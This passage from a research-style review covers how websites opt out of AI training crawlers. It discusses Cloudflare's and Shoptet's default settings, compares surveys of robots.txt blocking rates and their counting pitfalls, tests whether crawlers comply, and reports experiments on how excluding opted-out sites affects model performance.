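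The gap also affects which sites appear to be refusing. Vendor defaults produce 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the registry sample, where individual files produce 47%. Shoptet's line refuses training without naming CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while many sites with their own list of blocked crawlers drop out. The finding that one platform produces most of a country's refusals therefore holds for the sites on the Slovak list but not for Slovak sites in general. It may also be overstated for the Czech Republic, whose registry does not publish its domains.

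The figure of at most 2.09% for uptake of Cloudflare's managed robots.txt is too low for the same reason. It comes from the lists, but the managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the sample that use it are missing from the list. Those 47 sites would be about 3% of Cloudflare's Slovak customers if it serves a fifth of Slovak sites, which is roughly its share of the whole web, or about 6% if it serves a tenth. Both percentages are far below the 60% or more that a vendor default reaches.

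Other countries' lists probably miss refusals too, but how many they miss may differ, because that depends on how many owners name CCBot when they block AI crawlers. Among listed sites that block crawlers by name, the share that include CCBot ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

### Popular sites refuse more often

Opt-out rates vary with a site's popularity as well as its platform. Lawenda compared sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites that researchers use, with unranked sites. Ranked sites make up about 1% of each country's list and opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the others. In almost every country, the most popular sites opt out most often. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 41 (31.3%) opt out, compared with 0.70% of all listed German sites.

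The ratio is smallest in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where Shoptet's default raises the opt-out rate among small shops that seldom appear in the ranking. When all platform templates are excluded, ranked sites opt out 6.5 to 15.9 times as often as unranked sites. The gap also remains in a model that controls for country, platform and Cloudflare use.

There are several possible reasons. A large site is more likely to employ someone who maintains robots.txt, and its text may be worth more to an AI developer. The owner of a small site may have decided not to opt out, hoping AI search tools will send visitors. The data don't cover owners' resources or wishes, so we can't use them to tell which of these reasons apply.

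A vendor default removes many small sites of one type, such as online shops, while decisions by individual owners remove sites that many people read. Two countries with the same refusal rate could therefore lose quite different text. A forecast that applied the rate for leading sites to a whole national web would overestimate refusals many times over, and one that applied the national rate to leading sites would miss most of their refusals.

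### Cloudflare's settings from 2024 to 2026

Cloudflare delivers traffic for more than 20% of the web and can block a crawler in its own network before the request reaches the site. These blocks do not appear in robots.txt, so Lawenda's counts omit them, and intermediaries probably have more influence than his figures suggest.

In July 2024, Cloudflare introduced a free one-click setting that blocked AI crawlers and was off by default. According to Cloudflare (2025), more than 1 million customers turned it on within a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of its customers' sites that OpenAI's GPTBot visited fell from 35% to 29%, which the company links to more customers blocking the crawler.

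On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare changed how it handles AI crawlers on new domains, but its descriptions of the change seem to disagree. In *Content Independence Day* (2025), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company was "changing the default to block AI crawlers" unless they paid. The announcement that Gilbane (2025) reproduces also describes blocking by default, but adds that Cloudflare would ask the owner of every new domain at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers.

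Both descriptions appear to be correct. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that new domains would block training crawlers "by default unless domain owners chose otherwise". Cloudflare asked owners at sign-up and preset the answer to block, so the question was a vendor default with a prompt. Lawenda mentions only the question, which makes it sound like an active choice. Owners whose domains were already on Cloudflare kept their existing settings.

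On the same day, Cloudflare introduced its managed robots.txt, which adds an AI training opt-out to a site's robots.txt file. Owners had to enable it, though Cloudflare offered it as an option when they signed up new sites. By 24 September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used it, according to a Cloudflare press release (2025). The offer at sign-up may have helped it reach such a large number without being on by default.

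### The plan for September 2026 and what replaced it

Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot each crawl websites for both search and AI training. Multipurpose crawlers accounted for more than 36% of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network in 2026, according to Weiss and colleagues. Until September 2026, Cloudflare's blocks on AI training let these crawlers through, because blocking them could also have removed a site from search results.

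On 1 July 2026, *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, announced two changes for 15 September. First, new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents (which fetch pages on a person's behalf) from pages with advertisements, but still allow search crawlers. The reasoning was that an advertisement shows the owner wants a human to see the page.

Second, a crawler with several purposes would have to follow the strictest rule that applied to any of them. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot would be unable to reach any site whose owner had blocked training, even if the owner had done so with the old one-click switch. Those owners could opt out of the change in advance, but someone who turned on the switch in 2024 and ignored the notices could have lost their place in Google's results without making any new decision.

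Cloudflare revised both parts before they took effect. In August, Lee's *Say it once* described a new sign-up option, "I monetize from pages with ads on this domain". Training is disallowed by default for owners who select it. All other new customers start with no blocks, and agents are no longer blocked by default on anyone's pages. The preset for a new site without advertising went from disallowing AI training in July 2025 to allowing it about a year later.

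The same post set conditions for a crawler that combines search and training to keep its access to sites that disallow training. The crawler's operator must obey a no-training preference in robots.txt, offer a way to opt out of AI summaries, let site owners see which of their pages were available for training, and show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

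The settings that took effect on 15 September work as follows, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*:

| Training setting | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Crawlers used only for training |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search, with a request in robots.txt not to train | Blocked |
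| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked on the whole site, including for search | Blocked |

Existing blocks on training became the new robots.txt rule, so the sites that used them stayed in search results. For the three large search companies, "Disallow" works only if the company keeps its word, because its crawler still fetches the page. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honour such requests. Microsoft plans to read the new rule from early 2027. Until then, the rule alone gives site owners no assurance about what happens to pages that Bingbot collects.

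### How many owners kept each default

Cloudflare's published totals can't be used to measure the effect of a preset, because they combine owners who went looking for the switch with owners who accepted a preset at sign-up. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. The 17% is far above the 0.32% to 2.09% that Lawenda found for the managed robots.txt, partly because it includes network-level blocks.

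The total does not show how much the preset affected blocking. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of owners who joined under a preset block kept it, and that 2% of all other owners switched one on. The total would be 17% if only 16% of Cloudflare's sites had joined under the preset, and nearly all the blocks would come from the default. The total would also be 17% if that share of owners had deliberately decided to block and the preset had made no difference.

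None of these presets blocked search, so the low figure for search could mean either that owners distinguish carefully between search and training or that they never changed the settings.

Cloudflare could measure the default effect by grouping domains by the date they joined. Domains that joined just before and just after 1 July 2025 should have similar owners but had different presets. The same should be true of domains without advertising that joined before and after the reversal in 2026. Comparing the share of each group that blocks training a month after joining would give a nearly direct estimate of the effect, on a much larger scale than the Shoptet change.

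### Whose decision the signal expresses

When a crawler finds `ai-train=no` on a Czech shop's website, the signal doesn't show whether the shopkeeper or the platform chose it. Settings that platforms choose for site owners are weak evidence of what the owners want, just as high organ donor registration rates under an opt-out rule are weak evidence of what donors want.

The preset may go against the owner's interests. Lee gives the example of an online shop that wants AI companies to crawl and train on everything, so that a chatbot will recommend its sofas. Shoptet, whose customers are all online shops, may have judged that these shops care more about protecting their text, or that being found through search is enough for them. A survey of shopkeepers could show how many know about the setting and agree with it.

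An empty setting does not show what the owner wants either. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how creators protect their work from AI crawlers, reports that most of the artists it surveyed wanted to use robots.txt to refuse crawlers once they had learned more about it. Artists have more reason to object than most website owners, so their answers cannot be generalized to plumbers or sports clubs. But the survey does show that some sites are open to AI training only because their owners did not know how to refuse.

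Critics of Cloudflare's 2025 default objected more to the concentration of power than to sites refusing AI crawlers. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* argues that the change makes one company "a central arbiter of what information flows on the internet", and prefers open, community-developed solutions. Radsch, in *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, credits the policy with giving publishers more control but shares the concern about centralisation. The objection is serious because a few product managers can change the opt-out status of millions of sites, and it applies equally to a platform that leaves every site open.

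Lawenda compares three designs a platform could use. A preset refusal with a clear notice protects the most sites. A question at sign-up gives the best evidence of an informed choice, but it works as evidence only if neither answer is preselected, and Cloudflare's version preselected one. Having no preset leaves the decision to owners, most of whom never make it.

Even a deliberate choice can change after the owner has made it. Cloudflare periodically updates the list of crawlers in its robots.txt feature. In July 2026 it also added `use=reference` to the files of everyone who had already enabled the managed version. This setting asks crawlers to limit their use to indexing, short excerpts and links. Those owners had agreed to let Cloudflare maintain a refusal of AI training, but Cloudflare had not asked them about this additional restriction.

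## Counting the websites that block AI crawlers

Estimates of how many websites refuse AI crawlers range from under 1% to more than 60%. Lawenda's rate for German sites is below 1%, while *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) reports 60.0% for reputable news sites. Both figures can be right, because a blocking rate depends on which sites the researchers list, which crawlers they look for, what they accept as a refusal, and whether they count sites, robots.txt files or text.

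### The first large audit

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of these refusals. It sampled domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets derived from Common Crawl. The sample combined the 2,000 domains that supply the most text to each dataset, about 3,950 in all because the lists overlap, with 10,000 random domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. The audit used the Internet Archive's old copies of these roughly 14,000 domains to track their robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

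They measured text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. They counted a domain's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of these seven organisations from the whole site: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from restricted domains. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose within a year from under 3% to roughly a quarter (20% to 33%, depending on the dataset). Among large news sites, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Developers had already collected this text, so the April 2024 figures show how much of it a crawler could not have collected again if it obeyed that month's files.

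Counted by domain instead of by token, the rate is 26.5% for the 2,000 largest domains and 3.4% for the random sample. The rate also depends on the company. Among the largest C4 domains, those that block OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Many owners had probably not heard of the other crawlers or had not kept their lists up to date. On 4.5% of sites, the owners listed the wrong name for Anthropic's crawler. They blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it documents.

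Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. Domains whose terms forbid crawling or AI use supplied 43% of the tokens in C4 and about 53% in each of the other two datasets, although the margin of error for RefinedWeb is plus or minus 30 percentage points. Much of this text comes from domains that ban crawling in general. Lawenda searched terms pages in five countries for refusals of text and data mining or AI training and found them on fewer than one site in 1,000.

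A site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often don't match. Longpre and colleagues found terms that forbid crawling on 35.1% of sites with no robots.txt, and restrictive robots.txt files on 20.3% of sites with no terms. Nearly all the large domains had both documents by 2024, so both groups are probably small. Other sites allow non-commercial use in their terms but block crawlers in robots.txt, which also keeps out academic researchers. A lawyer may write the terms while a technician writes robots.txt, and a crawler normally reads only robots.txt.

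The audit's robots.txt figures may be a little low. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* estimates that the software used in an earlier study, apparently this audit, misread about 10% of robots.txt files and missed many refusals. The developers have since corrected the software.

### Newer surveys

Much of the growth came within a few months. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) reports that almost 125,000 sites had rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November. The data come from the HTTP Archive, which loads millions of websites every month. In 2025, the best-known AI crawlers appeared in the robots.txt files of just over 560,000 sites.

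*Somesite I Used To Crawl* followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. Among the very largest sites, the share blocking AI crawlers levelled off and then fell slightly, although Longpre and colleagues had forecast a continued rise. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belong to publishers that had licensed their content to OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. The rate can therefore fall because developers have paid for access rather than because owners have stopped objecting.

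Several later surveys cover more sites or more recent dates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited sites, which account for 95% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser. Cloudflare's Radar service regularly publishes a count for the 10,000 most popular domains. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web scraping, covers 11,100 sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news, covers about 500 publishers.

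*From robots.txt to ai.txt*, by Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, covers more domains than any other recent academic survey. Besides robots.txt, they collected ai.txt, a newer file for AI permissions, and llms.txt, which describes a site's content for language models. They found that robots.txt was still the main way to give crawlers permission, and that it rarely conflicted with ai.txt.

| Survey | Sites | Date of data | What counts | Result |
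|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Domains in three training datasets | April 2024 | Whole site closed to at least one of seven organisations | 26.5% of the largest 2,000; 3.4% of a random sample |
| *Somesite I Used To Crawl* | 40,455 popular sites with a robots.txt | October 2024 | Whole site closed to at least one AI crawler by name | 12% to 14% of the top tier; 8% to 10% of the rest |
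| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt | May 2025 | Whole site closed to at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |
| Calvano | 12.9 million sites | July 2025 | GPTBot named, whether to refuse or admit it | About 4% |
| Cloudflare | Top 10,000 domains | Mid-2025 | GPTBot refused, as a share of the robots.txt files found | 7.8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million sites | August and September 2025 | Whole site closed to GPTBot | 10.6% |
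| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 4 million domains | Published 2026 | Rules in robots.txt, ai.txt and llms.txt | Rules on AI crawlers mostly refuse them |
| Zyte | 11,100 popular sites | 2026 | An AI crawler named in a refusal | 12.7% of all sites; 64% of newspaper sites |
| IPTC | About 500 news publishers | 2026 | Site closed to at least one of 63 crawlers | 49% |

These rows do not form a time series. The share of sites blocking GPTBot was 10.6% in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 2025 survey and 8.4% in Zyte's 2026 survey, but the lists of sites differ, so the figures don't show a decline. Even repeated counts of the same sites can mislead. HasData (2026), another scraping company, reports that Cloudflare changed its settings in September 2026, which removed its managed AI notice from the sites that had carried it. A count based on the old wording would show fewer refusals even if no site owner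 had changed their mind.

### Reputable news and misinformation

If careful publishers refuse AI crawlers more often than careless ones, the text that remains available will be less reliable on average. To test this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy and political leaning of news outlets. They selected 3,369 reputable sites with high ratings for factual reporting and credibility, and 710 misinformation sites with low ratings for both. They requested each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and checked it for rules against 63 AI crawlers.

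Among the 3,179 reputable sites with a valid robots.txt, 1,908 (60.0%) blocked at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 45 of 493 misinformation sites (9.1%). Misinformation sites more often have no robots.txt, so the gap is wider among all working sites, at 57.8% against 6.7%. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

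Archived robots.txt files show that the share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had given it partial access disallowed it completely.

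Popularity might explain why reputable sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, since popular sites refuse more often and the reputable sites are more popular on average. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity ranks of the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites that refuse. The two groups looked similar down to about rank 10,000 and diverged after that, so the team concluded that popularity was not the whole explanation. This test is weak because it leaves out the sites that do not refuse, and it would be better to compare refusal rates among reputable and misinformation sites of equal popularity.

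The team's check of misinformation sites in the top 10,000 is a more direct test of whether popularity explains the gap. Of the 14 sites it could reach, four (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler. That is about four times the rate for all working misinformation sites, so popularity probably does explain part of the gap. With only 14 sites, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 55%, but even 55% is below the rate for reputable sites.

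Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern using ratings from the same organisation. In their study, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. The rates were 58.0% for politically neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Both studies depend on one organisation's judgements, which mainly cover English-language media.

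Reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in whether their servers deliver pages to AI crawlers than in what their robots.txt files disallow. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name "ClaudeBot", 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under the name "anthropic-ai", the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hosting companies or security software may account for many of these refusals, because only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both names also disallowed them in robots.txt. Misinformation sites therefore block AI crawlers more often than their robots.txt files suggest.

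### Common errors in counting

Counting only popular sites overstates how often the web as a whole blocks AI crawlers. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 25.2% of the top thousand sites block GPTBot, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000 and 10.6% of the top million. Lists drawn from Common Crawl understate blocking, as Lawenda's Slovak sample showed, because they omit many sites that block Common Crawl's own crawler. Blocking also varies by type of site, and only 4.0% of shopping sites block GPTBot.

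Some surveys report the percentage of robots.txt files that block a crawler, not the percentage of sites. Cloudflare found that 7.8% of files disallowed GPTBot, but only 37% of its top 10,000 domains had a file, so the rate across all 10,000 was about 2.9%. Calvano found a robots.txt file on 94% of sites. One likely reason for the difference is that lists of popular domains include many that no one visits in a browser. Thunderbit (2026), which sells data-extraction software, notes that such lists contain domains that only deliver files or connect other services.

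Percentages can mislead when they count only the robots.txt files that mention a crawler. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of datasets that pair images with text, reports a 97.1% refusal rate for "anthropic-ai", based on 1,689 of the 1,739 items whose robots.txt mentions that name. Across all 1.1 million items analyzed, the rate is 0.15%.

A site can also name a crawler in robots.txt without refusing it. Calvano notes that Vimeo's robots.txt closes most of the video site to GPTBot but opens its blog and several marketing pages. According to *terms.txt* (2026), GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites in Cloudflare's data most often refuse and also the one they most often explicitly allow. The number of sites that "mention" or "have rules for" a crawler is therefore an upper limit on the number that refuse it by name.

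Rules aimed at all robots cause more disagreement. A site that blocks every crawler also blocks AI crawlers, but its owner may have had no view on AI. Zyte found that 12.7% of sites refused AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% blocked all robots, and it concluded that nearly four in ten "effectively block" AI. The 27.2% figure looks too high. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, under 2% of popular sites blocked all crawlers, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Zyte may have included sites that block all robots from only one section, such as a shopping cart.

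The 4.0% for Google's search crawler is also a useful baseline, because few owners would block that crawler specifically. If the same sites also block GPTBot, about 6.6 of GPTBot's 10.6 percentage points reflect decisions about AI. A survey that reports no such baseline, and does not explain how it treats rules that apply to all crawlers, may be counting private or unfinished sites as objecting to AI.

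A figure for sites that block "at least one AI crawler" counts a site that refuses one company the same as a site that refuses them all. Among sites that block AI crawlers by name in the five countries Lawenda studied, between 20% and 42% name only one operator's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers and refuse others, as a result of licensing. No single developer loses access to every site in an "at least one" total, so estimating how much access a developer has lost requires the blocking rate for its own crawler.

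Many totals also mix training crawlers with those that build a search index or fetch a page to answer a user's question. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues included PetalBot, which Huawei uses for its search services and assistant. Misinformation sites refused PetalBot most often in four of the six snapshots, so some sites in those totals may not have objected to training. The list that IPTC tracks includes Bingbot and the Internet Archive's crawlers. Reporting a separate rate for each crawler avoids this problem. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's survey, 10.6% of sites refused GPTBot and 6.5% refused ChatGPT-User, which opens pages at a user's request.

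Robots.txt does not show blocking by a site's server or network. To detect it, researchers request the same page first as an ordinary browser and then under an AI crawler's name. Using this method, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 1,433 of the top 10,000 sites blocked both "ClaudeBot" and "anthropic-ai". Only 35 of them also disallowed those names in robots.txt, so a count based on robots.txt would have missed nearly all of these sites. The true number is probably higher, because another 1,487 sites blocked the researchers' software whatever name it used.

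Surveys can also miss the sites most likely to refuse AI crawlers when those sites block the researchers' own crawler. IPTC keeps such publishers in its count. Dropping them would probably lower the percentages, since the remaining publishers would be more open to crawlers, though IPTC warns that every percentage would rise.

The opposite mismatch is also common. HasData found that 39.5% of sites that banned GPTBot in robots.txt still delivered pages to a request using that name. These sites rely on the crawler to obey. The test may undercount them, because OpenAI publishes GPTBot's IP addresses, and some servers may admit the real crawler but reject requests that use its name from other addresses.

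### Why one study finds 34% and another 60%

Two of the studies seem to disagree about news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 34.2% of news outlets refuse GPTBot, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues report that 60.0% of reputable news sites refuse at least one AI crawler. Both teams collected their data in 2025 and took their lists from Media Bias/Fact Check. Changing one part of the definition at a time accounts for the difference:

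| Sites | Crawler | Source | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,668 rated outlets | GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 34.2% |
| Outlets with high factual reporting | GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 55.4% |
| Reputable sites, archived files | GPTBot | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 52.5% |
| Reputable sites, current files | At least one of 63 | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 60.0% |

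Leaving out the less reliable outlets raises the share of websites that block AI crawlers by 21 percentage points. Switching to the other team's sample lowers it by three points, and counting sites that block any AI crawler, instead of only GPTBot, raises it by more than seven. When the studies count the same crawler and similar outlets, their results are within three points of each other.

A third figure in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's paper seems to differ even more, with a little over 14% of sites in the "News & Politics" category refusing GPTBot. These sites come from Cloudflare's classification of the top million sites, which probably includes many small sites that no one has rated for accuracy. The 55% figure is the better starting point for predicting what OpenAI can collect from established, accurate newspapers, and the 14% figure is better for all popular sites about news or politics.

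### Do the crawlers obey?

A refusal in robots.txt reduces the available data only if crawlers obey it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested this with two websites run by its researchers. One site's robots.txt disallowed all robots, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Over six months from September 2024, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed: ClaudeBot, CCBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and search crawler, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but collected pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file.

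The team also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The tools built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and stayed out. Of 23 crawlers that other companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one obeyed the file. One misread it because of a bug, one usually did not request it, and 20 never requested it.

The large developers' training crawlers mostly complied with robots.txt, while small companies' tools for fetching single pages mostly did not. This may explain some of the conflict between compliance tests and publishers' complaints. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers accused of bypassing robots.txt may treat crawling for training differently from fetching a page for a user. But if a company trains on its users' conversations, text that an assistant fetched for a user could still enter the training data, even if the site blocks the company's training crawler.

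Two small websites provide limited evidence. Most of the 24 crawler names on the researchers' list never appeared in their visitor records, and they could recognise only crawlers that identified themselves. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite another study that found moderate compliance among AI bots, and they attribute some of the violations to programs that used another crawler's name. Such programs can make a developer look less compliant in a site's visitor records than it is.

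Records of crawler visits cannot show whether Google and Apple keep a page out of training when its owner opts out, because their search crawlers fetch the page either way. Owners opt out by blocking Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler visits under those names. An outsider would need access to the company's training data to check whether it complied.

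## What blocked websites remove from training text, and the effect on models

A developer that obeys a site's refusal loses the text on that site. The harm to the model depends on how much text the site holds, whether other sites carry the same text, and whether the model would have learned anything from it. A blocking rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm and can overstate or understate it.

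### From blocked sites to missing text

A small share of sites can hold a much larger share of the text. For example, a set of 1,000 sites might include 990 with 10 pages each and 10 with 1,000 pages each. If five small sites and five large ones block AI crawlers, that 1% of sites removes about a quarter of the pages from the training text. The real web is similar in that popular sites block crawlers most often.

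Filtering for quality can widen the difference, because developers seldom train on everything they crawl. FineWeb-Edu, an English dataset built from Common Crawl, keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, which favours explanatory articles over shop listings. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) identified the sites whose refusals removed the most documents from this dataset. Nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, held about 10 billion tokens, while ten large news sites, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, held about 1 billion.

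Websites that opt out of AI training are also a common source of obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a revised set of short factual questions, each with web pages that support the answer. It leaves out every question whose supporting pages belonged to publishers that use the opt-out controls of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. Many of the questions concern niche subjects that few websites cover, so the share removed would probably be lower for common knowledge.

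Copies on other sites reduce the loss. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word parts with pages from three sites that refuse crawlers. Removing all the sites that refuse had a modest effect on these matches:

| Source of the matching passage | Documents with a match, before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% | −25% |
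| Medical Xpress, a health news site | 0.702% | 0.637% | −9% |
| Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site | 0.539% | 0.348% | −35% |

Many of the remaining *New York Times* passages came from blogs and other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles. Medical Xpress republishes material from universities and news agencies that also appears on other sites. But a match can be a single quoted paragraph, so these figures overstate how much of each article survives.

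### Training a model with and without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues define the *data compliance gap* as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the crawled data and one trained without the sites that opted out. To measure it, they removed from the FineWeb-Edu dataset every document whose site, as of January 2025, disallowed crawling by any of the main AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot. The filtered version had 8% fewer tokens. The mix of topics and formats hardly changed, except that the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose.

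The team then trained one model on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%.

The second model's small lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5% there, against 52.2% for the model trained on everything, and guessing would give 50%. Across the other nine tests, the model trained on everything was ahead by 41.4% to 41.1%. Differences this small are probably noise. Some of the tests were also too hard for both models to reveal a gap between them. On one with five possible answers, they scored 20.8% and 20.2%, about what guessing would give.

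Next, the researchers simulated a web on which all news publishers refuse. They removed 1,158 publishers from the filtered data, which took out about another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6%. Its scores also held up on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where news should help most. Fan and colleagues think republished articles and other sources supplied the same facts.

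On a more detailed test of factual knowledge, however, the model trained without blocked sites did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims deliberately altered to deceive a language model. The team suggests that this is because scientific and medical publishers use many tables, and newspaper articles help a model to recognise false claims. They did not test either explanation separately.

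The medical experiment used less compute. It started with a model already trained without the blocked sites and finished that model's training twice, once with the blocked medical sites added back and once without them.

| Test | Total training | Without blocked medical sites | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from biomedical research | 100 billion tokens | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| Questions from biomedical research | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4% | 63.0% |
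| Public health and science claims | 100 billion tokens | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Public health and science claims | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5% | 46.9% |

After the longer training, adding the medical sites raised scores on both tests by 1.6 to 2.4 points. This gain is probably real, though small, because adding news sites or mathematics and science sites instead changed the same scores by at most 1.1 points. Adding the blocked news sites made no consistent difference to scores on questions about news. The medical sites contributed about ten times as many tokens as the news sites, so the amount of text, rather than its subject, may explain why only the medical sites helped in their own field.

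### Why a larger model might lose more

Blocking websites cannot remove knowledge that a model was too small to learn in the first place. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. Their model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without blocked sites answered 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%, and the margin of error on each score is nearly three points. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles. Some of the questions may be easy to answer by elimination, but a large model clearly has far more of this knowledge to lose. It may also learn a fact from fewer copies, so losing one source would matter less. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

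The experiment also tests the effect of changing the mix of training text, not of having less of it. Each small model trained on 100 billion tokens from a collection of more than 4 trillion, so when the blocked sites were removed, other pages replaced them. A developer that already uses every suitable page would have no spare pages to use as replacements.

The comparison also started from incomplete data. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt at the time of each visit, so even the "unfiltered" version lacked pages from sites that already blocked its crawler, CCBot. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing mostly older copies. The loss of recent text, which matters for knowledge of recent events, could be larger.

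More sites may also refuse AI crawlers now than in January 2025, partly because of Cloudflare's presets for new domains. The news experiment partly accounts for this by removing a whole sector, but losing medical publishers could harm models more.

A better test would be to train a large model twice under 2026 opt-outs, once with the sites that refuse and once without them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest large project is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens that exclude sites that had opted out. The models did well against other open models on multilingual tests. A developer can therefore respect opt-outs and still build a capable model, but without a matching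 model trained on all the data, the project does not measure how much removing those sites affected performance.

### English and other languages

The Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. In January 2025, they fetched robots.txt from the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site refused any of the AI crawlers that Fan and colleagues had considered, the team removed its pages from every crawl since 2013. If they could not obtain a file, they kept the site, as an opt-out rule allows.

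| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | About 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | About 4% |

The percentages are safer to use than the totals, because elsewhere the paper gives 3.6 trillion tokens for roughly a third of the multilingual data, which doesn't match the table's 15 trillion. The two rows are also not quite comparable, because the English dataset had already been filtered for educational pages, which may have raised the share from publishers that opt out.

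The multilingual losses fell mainly on European languages with plenty of text, so the 4% average is a poor guide to small languages, which have less text to spare. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters trained for 34 European languages. The developers had 397 billion tokens of English but only 0.5 billion of Maltese and 0.3 billion of Irish. They repeated the Maltese and Irish text more than twice to give small languages more weight. A developer with so little text in a language has no unused pages to replace those that are lost.

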